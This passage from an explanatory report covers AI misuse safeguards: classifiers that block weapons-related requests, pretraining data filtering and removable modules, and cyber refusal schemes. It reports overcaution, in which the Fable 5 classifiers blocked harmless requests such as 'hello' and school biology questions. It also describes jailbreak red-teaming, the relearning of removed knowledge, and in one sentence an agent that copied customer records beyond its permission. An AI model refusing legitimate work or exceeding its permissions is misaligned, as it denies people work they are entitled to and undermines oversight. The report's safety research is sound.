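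The classifiers refused more requests when they covered a broader subject and when users had more expertise. With the team's improvements applied to the full range of weapons instead of chemical weapons alone, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. On 1,000 ordinary user questions about chemistry, the chemical-weapons version blocked 3.4% in addition to those that Claude itself refused. It wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of school and university exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for people with graduate training. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so some of the errors came from the classifiers' limited capability.

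A public demonstration in February 2025 then gave people a week to attack a version that covered chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated repeat offenders and patched the weakness. Still, the result shows that a low refusal rate and strong resistance in automated tests don't guarantee that determined people will fail.

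### The January 2026 version

An answer can look harmless to a classifier that reads it without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then reads the answer alongside it. In human testing, it had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the older pair. It also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

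To save computing, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. It checks all traffic and can't refuse anything itself, but passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. A false alarm at this stage uses a little more computing and doesn't bother the user, so the team could set a low threshold and use a fairly weak model. About 10% of traffic went on to the exchange classifier. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut the computing needed to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used alone.

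The final version uses an even cheaper first stage. While a language model writes, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results:

- Estimated probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training the team averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

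The probe on its own blocked harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But its mistakes on jailbreak attempts overlapped less with theirs, so a combination did better than either alone. In the final system the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The two raw scores then count almost equally:

- Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

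The team paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Found per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing cost relative to older pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
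| Older input and output pair | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The team measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded the system's decisions without acting on them. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the same system and found no universal jailbreak.

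The saving in computing is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because it is based on very few events. At the older pair's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks, with a more than 10% chance of seeing one or none. The tests also differed in which model the classifiers protected and, in some cases, in the questions and rewards. For the version with two classifiers in sequence, participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that produced full answers to all the questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Experts could also find universal jailbreaks for the final version.

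Much of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training data or a different threshold. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025, which suggests that refusals fell to less than a seventh. The difference is smaller in their own table, where the older design, retrained and measured again, refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two of the newer systems also refused less than the final one.

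Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that got past the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. This loss of accuracy gives some protection even when a classifier fails, but the protection weakens as models improve, since a stronger model may still be useful to an attacker after losing the same share of its ability.

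### Why Anthropic widened the block

Until June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic released Fable 5 that month, it said it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers using the model for advanced research, and the model's growing ability to complete real scientific tasks. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead.

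In one test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies often use to carry genes into a patient's cells. The model underlying Fable 5 did better than specialised protein models, although it had not been trained specifically for the task. Gene therapists need such predictions, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and that person's request need not mention weapons. A rule against weapon-making procedures would let that request through, while a rule against virus design would also block gene therapists.

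Classifiers could more easily separate harmful biology requests from legitimate ones when models were weaker. The main concern in 2025 was a novice who needed a recipe, and a recipe for a known weapon differs from most ordinary science. A trained team with a laboratory may instead want help with a single hard research problem, and a drug company may be working on the same problem. The classifiers had improved by 2026, but the harmful requests they had to catch were much closer to legitimate ones.

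Anthropic argues that such teams exist, citing the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which finds that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic also expects sophisticated attackers to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A state programme could employ people who know how a legitimate virologist would phrase a question, so polished scientific language is poor evidence that a request is honest.

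### What the August revision still blocks

Anthropic's August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. This mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

Live vaccines show why this remaining group is so hard to screen. A vaccine maker and an attacker may need identical advice on growing the pathogen. The vaccine maker later weakens it and the attacker spreads it, but a conversation about growing it may mention neither step. The same problem arises in toxicology. Captopril's developers were interested in snake-venom components because they make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner would want them for the same reason.

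An exchange classifier helps when the question and answer together reveal something that neither reveals alone. But they don't show what the user will do next, so when the decision depends on that, Anthropic checks the user instead. It exempted some manually vetted users from its earlier classifiers, and life scientists can now apply for looser safeguards through a verification programme.

The boundary has hardly moved since. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The company judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model is below CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. That uncertainty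 is a reason to keep the block wide, because if the company waited until it was sure the model had reached CB-2, the model might already have helped someone build a new weapon.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, updated after that release, still advises against using either Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. A later model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted organisations.

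### What blocking costs biologists

Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, found that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one that contained only the word "hello". The Register covered his bug report in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Famulare noted that no files or program code were present when the block occurred, so ordinary overcaution about biology doesn't readily explain it. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that asking what a prion is also triggered the switch. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

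*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

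Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One question that Fable 5 blocked was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be chance, but the gap between the life sciences and mathematics is too large for that. The test was run before the August revision, so it doesn't show how often the current classifier blocks schoolwork. It confirms that the launch version responded to biology as a subject, largely regardless of danger, roughly as Anthropic had said it would.

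How much users lose when a request goes to a fallback model depends on how much less capable that model is. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that in a blind comparison, its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from the unrestricted version to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The difference hardly matters to a student asking about cell division, but it may be the main reason for a researcher looking for a new drug target to use the stronger model. The gap has presumably narrowed since Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.

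Blocks also interrupt users' work. Anthropic says a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back, in which case the original request may trigger another fallback. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories too, so a biologist can trigger a block by attaching a paper. Programmers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves; otherwise a blocked request stops. In the independent test, blocks appeared as errors, and its author warned that a single error could halt a larger automated job.

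Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, which it says disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It justifies including biology by saying that the category had one of the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The Fable 5.1 system card uses "false positive" to mean a request that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block much of virology and drug design, so a blocked question from an honest virologist may not count as a false positive in the company's figures. If every blocked legitimate request counted, the rate for professional biologists would probably be high, but Anthropic has not published it.

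Anthropic defends the broad block mainly by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general release by weeks or months. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Anthropic should have held the model back, since biologists would then have had only the older model, which is what a fallback gives them. It is less convincing for a researcher who has credentials and still can't get access. The fair comparison for that researcher is with a working verification programme, and each month without one delays legitimate research.

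### Reading the published rates

The rates in these sources look comparable, but the researchers and the company counted different things.

| Published figure | What was counted |
|---|---|
| 0.38 points more refusals (2025) | Conversations, with a classifier for chemical weapons only |
| 0.05% refused (2026) | Individual queries, with a classifier for all four kinds of weapon |
| Fewer than 5% with a fallback (Fable 5 at launch) | Whole sessions, with fallbacks on any restricted subject |
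| 36% blocked (independent test) | Exam questions, half of them in the life sciences and chemistry |
| About 85% fewer fallbacks (August 2026) | Biology fallbacks compared with the launch version |

A session with many exchanges is counted if even one of them is blocked. If 0.05% of queries triggered a block and the blocks fell at random, about 1% of sessions with 20 queries would contain at least one. But blocks cluster among people in particular fields, so converting between per-query and per-session rates requires the underlying records. A per-session rate also doesn't show how much of each session a block affected. If a 20-query conversation stays on Opus after the second message, the remaining 18 answers come from the weaker model, but the session still counts only once.

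The 85% reduction also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the revised classifier misses. Suppose the launch version sent 1,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, 20 of them harmful, and the revised version sends 150. Those 150 might include all 20 harmful requests or only five, and the reduction would be 85% either way. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no rate.

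Live traffic can't easily supply that rate, since requests that get past a classifier aren't flagged. One partial remedy is to have another system review the conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering and flags suspicious ones for later review, without blocking them. On Fable 5, it identified 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. These figures cover all kinds of harm, and they measure agreement between two automated systems, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both miss. A more direct test would be to run the classifier on the same set of harmful biology requests before and after each revision, using requests written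 by experts and kept out of the training data. Anthropic could publish the share caught each time without releasing the requests.

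## Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

An attacker who gets past a refusal classifier can use any hazardous knowledge in the model behind it. Data filtering aims to keep that knowledge out of the model. EleutherAI, the research group that led *Deep Ignorance*, argues that a model without knowledge of bomb-making is not much use to a bomber, even if it answers every question.

Filtering training data only helps if a developer can leave out the hazardous capability without losing much else. Experiments suggest this is possible for specialist facts, such as those in parts of biology. There is far less evidence for cyber security, and persuasion and agency probably can't be filtered out at all.

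### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered biology

A team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built a two-stage filter. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then searched the training data for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main training set. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could check the rest, to separate text about biothreats from ordinary biology that used the same words. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

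The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data. For the strong filter, they removed everything the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that contained more specialist text. For the weak filter, they used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

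The filter was deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier had 44% precision at 98% recall, meaning that when it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Wrongly removing a document doesn't interrupt anyone's work the way blocking a request does, but every user gets a model that wasn't trained on it.

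To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking.

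Circuit breaking is a safeguard that developers add after training. It changes the model so that its internal activations become very different on hazardous text but stay nearly the same on harmless text. Neither method caused any apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and school subjects other than biology.

### What the filtered models withstood

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking when the team trained the models further. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking also wore off after training on harmless encyclopedia articles, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents might remove it by accident. Training on the same articles did not increase the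 filtered models' knowledge of biothreats.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone supplied. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on these questions, while circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection against several attacks, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with a supplied abstract.

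A search tool could supply such passages automatically. The paper argues that this adds little uplift, because anyone with the tool could search for themselves. That argument is convincing when the user needs a single fact, but less so when the model can read a hundred papers and work out which of their methods can be combined.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of ten thousand steps would cost about $50. They treat this as enough training to restore the knowledge that filtering removed, and assume that the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it. *Deep Ignorance* considers the text a bigger obstacle than the computing, and suggests that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

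### More precise filters

Anthropic's filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. The filter did not significantly reduce performance on ordinary science, prose or code. But the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the test could hardly have shown a large effect, and the team did not try to restore the knowledge by further training.

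The team also found that a classifier's accuracy on artificial examples poorly predicted how well it would filter real training data. A classifier built on a larger model was the most accurate at sorting test documents written by language models. But when the team added it as a second check in filtering, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter.

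Filtering whole documents may be too coarse, since a long harmless article can contain two hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology instead. Their largest model took about 30 times as much compute to train with document filtering as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well, and more than 7,000 times as much with token filtering.

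The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model, which weakens the argument that a model must understand a hazard to avoid it. The experiment shows that a filter can separate two neighbouring subjects, but not harmful and legitimate uses of the same fact.

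### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer who wants one model with knowledge of advanced virology and another without it would have to train both, which is very expensive for large models. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get both from one training run. During training, each piece of text produces gradients, which determine how the model's parameters change. The method blocks some of these gradients so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network. The developer can later delete that part, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

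Shilov and colleagues tried a version of this on models with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They removed biology in four ways, then measured how much additional training on biology each model needed to match one with nothing removed.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
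| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to removable parameters | 92 million tokens |

Confinement resisted relearning as well as the stricter filter did, and it preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. It slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

The method can also work when some of the hazardous text is unlabelled. In a smaller experiment, the team treated Spanish as the hazardous subject and left 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part of the network, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it would be. Once training on the labelled text had built up Spanish in the removable part, the unlabelled text mostly changed that part too.

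Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that is rare enough to stand in for specialised code. One training run gives 16 possible combinations. They measured what remained after deleting a module by comparison with an ordinary model trained on everything:

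- Compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ all the training it received

A low ratio on a removed subject means that little knowledge of it is left. GRAM roughly matched data filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A ratio of 0.60 may still leave a good deal of knowledge, because models tend to learn quickly at first and more slowly later.

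Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject to test whether further training could restore the removed knowledge, so an attacker with more resources would probably recover more of it. They also measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

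Many large models contain subnetworks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge from a model's ordinary experts into removable ones. If the method proves reliable, a developer could use it on an existing model instead of training a new one.

### Models trained on genomes and proteins

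Specialised biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences. Hazardous material should be easier to find in these than in prose, because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. The developers of the protein model ESM3 left many viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the Evo models among only a handful of biological design tools with any safeguards of this kind.

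Several groups have tested whether the exclusion held. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell what share of the lost ability came back. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also examined Evo 2's internal activations. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* summarises the result as showing that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. A model's poor output on hazardous tasks is therefore not enough to show that a filter worked.

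Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on other proteins but worse on viral proteins, and this gap grew with model size. But the effect was very uneven across virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences, and were the only family for which the model clearly became worse at predicting the effects of mutations. An average over all viruses therefore overstates how protective the filter was for most of them.

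Further training on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more training, but even for the largest, the computing cost only $47–79. A scarcity of hazardous text might protect a language model, but scarcity gives little protection here because many viral sequences are public. The remaining barrier is the skill needed to retrain a model, and Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify such tools or build their own.

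### Exploits, persuasion and planning

Filtering works best when a capability depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text worked less well and sometimes left models easier to attack. It hypothesizes that filtering can remove knowledge but not propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. Applying this distinction to cyber security, persuasion and agents is mostly inference.

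The exception is GRAM's cyber security module. Deleting it made the model worse at predicting the text of cyber security papers, but the experiment did not test whether the model became worse at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). To write an exploit, a model has to understand what code does and how it fails when the input is unexpected. It can learn that from ordinary programs, bug reports and fixes. A filter strict enough to remove this understanding would probably also make the model very bad at programming.

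The Lisp module suggests that narrower filtering might work. If a developer can separate one programming language from the rest, it might also be able to leave out the manuals for particular attack tools or rare industrial control systems. Attackers would then have to supply the manuals themselves, but a model that programs well could probably learn from them. Developers also train models on programming tasks after the initial training on text, and this could strengthen the same skills without any hazardous documents. A developer that tried to lower cyber capability in training would need to test both exploit writing and ordinary programming to see whether it had reduced only the first.

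Persuasion is even harder to remove because models can learn it from almost anything people write, including advertisements, sermons and product reviews. A developer could filter out guides to running networks of fake accounts, but the model would write just as well without them. Rathi and Radford say a model should be able to write good prose without helping with disinformation campaigns. However, their experiment removed medical knowledge, which, unlike manipulative writing, has its own vocabulary.

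An agent learns to plan partly from general text and partly from practice on tasks. The agent that copied customer records needed only ordinary database skills. Developers might remove knowledge of how people test and supervise AI systems instead of filtering out these general skills. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research that describes how a model could deceive its developers, sabotage work or cheat on its training objective. They think this might make models less able to do these things and less likely to try.

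Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, described a similar plan in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. He planned to measure how much discussion of AI safety there is in training data, then train models without it. The biology results give some reason to expect that these models would know less about evading supervision. If the *Deep Ignorance* hypothesis about propensities is right, filtering is less likely to reduce their inclination to evade it. An agent can also exceed its permission through carelessness, without knowing anything about how people supervise it.

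### Why filtering matters most for open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can screen requests, monitor accounts and tighten safeguards after release. Once a model's weights are public, users can run it without the classifier that screens requests and train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. A model trained on filtered data at least starts without the hazardous knowledge, and anyone who wants to add it has to find the text and train the model on it.

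Some developers already filter the training data of open-weight models. According to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train models. According to *Deep Ignorance*, none of the developers that had mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether a filter removed the knowledge or only a few obvious documents.

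Removable modules might make open release safer while taking less away from legitimate users. A developer could delete the virology module from the public version and keep it in a hosted version for verified researchers. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, quotes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei mentioning modular training as one of several methods that may make open-weight models safer.

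A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which is an advantage for closed models. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. The provider could then update the database or cut off access without retraining the model.

### Why better models may fill the gaps

Even if a filter removes a fact from the training data, a model may be able to infer it from the facts that remain. Someone who knows enough virology can sometimes predict the result of an experiment they have never read about, and a capable model might too.

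The experiments on model size, in which filtering became more effective as models grew, don't necessarily contradict this. They compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and both may be improving. The filtered model's ability matters to an attacker, however far it lags behind the unfiltered one. Between the smallest and largest models that Maiwald and colleagues tested, the unfiltered model's score for predicting the effects of viral mutations, the task the filter was meant to prevent, rose by 0.196. The score of a model trained without viral proteins still rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, although this filter had left in some closely related proteins from other organisms.

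The filtering experiments on language models described here used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters and mainly tested recall and text prediction. They therefore provide little evidence about how well filtering would work on a much larger model that can reason for hours and run its own searches. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will fail as models become more capable. The forum discussion *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises the same doubt about removable modules.

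Researchers could test this safely by removing a harmless specialty, such as one branch of medicine, from the training data of a capable reasoning model. They could then give the model general textbooks and plenty of time, and count how many of the missing facts it works out. If it recovers many of them, a developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge would also have to filter out the facts the model reasoned from. In biology, more and more of those would be facts that ordinary students and doctors need.

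## Cyber security tasks that serve both attack and defence

Because data filtering offers little protection in cyber security, developers rely mainly on trained refusals and classifiers. Both depend on the text of a request, which often doesn't show whether the target's owner has agreed to the work.

### Permission is outside the text

Suppose two people ask a model to look for a way into the same hospital's booking system. The hospital has hired one of them to test it, and the other wants to steal patient records. Both may find the same flaw and write the same exploit to check that it works. Only the thief is committing a crime, because computer crime laws generally prohibit access without the owner's permission, whatever the technique.

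Attackers and defenders may use the same tools. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 post by the AI security company Irregular, gives the examples of Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits.

Permission matters less at the earliest stage, when someone is looking for flaws. Anyone can read open-source code, and a person who finds a flaw in it has usually done nothing wrong yet. They may report it to the maintainers or use it to attack companies that run the program. A classifier that sees only the search would have to predict which they will do.

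Besides simply allowing or refusing a request, Irregular recommends that developers consider allowing it while monitoring the user, asking for verification first, or refusing it and continuing to monitor the user. Some useful facts are easier to establish than intent, such as how long ago a flaw was published. A developer might refuse requests to write an exploit for a flaw published this week but allow them for an old flaw that most systems should have patched. This delay gives owners time to install the fix, though it does little for those who never do.

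### Anthropic's four classes

In July 2026, Anthropic published the rules for Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which divide requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, security tests of industrial control systems, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
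| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from occasional false positives |

The rules divide tasks less cleanly than the class names suggest. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as moving data out of a network or evading detection. It prohibits them because they help attackers far more than defenders and often appear in real attacks. So even the top class depends on a judgement about average benefit and harm, and its prohibitions block some honest testers.

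Much of the daily work of professional security testers falls in the high-risk class, so blocking the whole class is a temporary measure until verified testers can be given access.

### A boundary that depends on competitors

Finding flaws can fall into either dual-use class, depending on uplift. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a flaw, it is better for defenders to find it with Fable 5 and fix it. The company still blocks automated exploit writing, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch.

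Anthropic applies the same idea to jailbreaks in a draft severity scale that runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors.

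The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

With a fixed boundary, defenders who use Fable 5 would lose a capability that attackers could get from another model. But a moving boundary requires Anthropic to keep testing its competitors' models, and it gives those competitors some control over Anthropic's safeguards. If every developer adopted a moving boundary, the least cautious one would effectively set the limit for all.

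Whether a model "can find" a flaw is also a matter of degree. A cheap model might find a certain flaw once in fifty attempts, and Fable 5 might find it every time. An attacker who wants to search thousands of programs would gain a great deal from the more reliable model. Anthropic refers to flaws that other models can't "easily" find, which could cover this difference, but it doesn't specify how large the difference has to be.

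The classifier also can't tell from a request alone how hard a flaw is to find, because nobody knows that until someone has found it. A request to check a file for security problems looks the same whether the file contains a textbook mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but it then has to judge the difficulty of a flaw found by a much stronger model. This may be one reason why Anthropic blocks so many low-risk requests.

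### Rating what a request would do

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme with five dimensions that counts the benefit to defenders separately from the danger. Most of the team worked at Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the work. The team asked security experts to write and label requests, then revised the scheme whenever two similar-looking requests seemed to deserve different treatment.

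| Dimension | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | Expected harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | Expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
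| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common |

The dimensions can separate requests that older classifications group together. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, has a single category for requests to make software start automatically, whether on a Windows computer or on Cisco network equipment. Linder and colleagues rate the request as low risk and quite common on Windows, where many ordinary programs do this. They rate it as medium risk and quite uncommon on the Cisco equipment, partly because an intruder there is harder to detect.

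Some safeguards deliberately ignore what users say about their purpose. In one example, two requests both asked for files that might contain passwords to be collected from a company's cloud storage and for the access logs then to be deleted. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other, purely because the opening words differed. A safeguard that depends on those words won't stop an attacker who thinks to change them.

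Ignoring purpose completely goes too far in one respect, though. A developer could disregard claims of permission, which may be false, and still refuse anyone who admits to a crime, since people have little reason to lie about that.

Both schemes can classify a common defensive request. Suppose an engineer asks a model to scan her company's private code for the weaknesses in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of serious security risks in web applications. Linder and colleagues rate this request's offensive contribution as minimal, because the model would point out flaws without exploiting them. They rate a similar request, which also asks for fixes, as quite common. They don't publish the other three ratings, but by their definitions the risk would probably be low, the defensive benefit significant, and the complexity at the level of someone with a few years' experience.

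Under Anthropic's scheme, the request is low-risk dual use as long as other models can find the same flaws. The table below adds two versions of the request that are more dangerous. The ratings in the middle column are from Linder and colleagues, and those in the right-hand column come from applying Anthropic's published rules.

| Request | Offensive contribution | Anthropic's class |
|---|---|---|
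| Scan private code for common flaws | Minimal | Low-risk dual use |
| Also write exploits for them | Meaningful | High-risk dual use |
| Also find targets and attack them | Full or near-full | High-risk dual use |

The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues illustrate allows requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so the engineer would get her scan. Anthropic's rules would probably allow it too, but the safety margin might block it. The schemes also differ in whether a rating depends on what current models can do. The same request would move into Anthropic's high-risk class if her code contained a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Linder and colleagues define technical complexity without reference to current models' abilities, so their rating would stay the same when a competitor released a better model.

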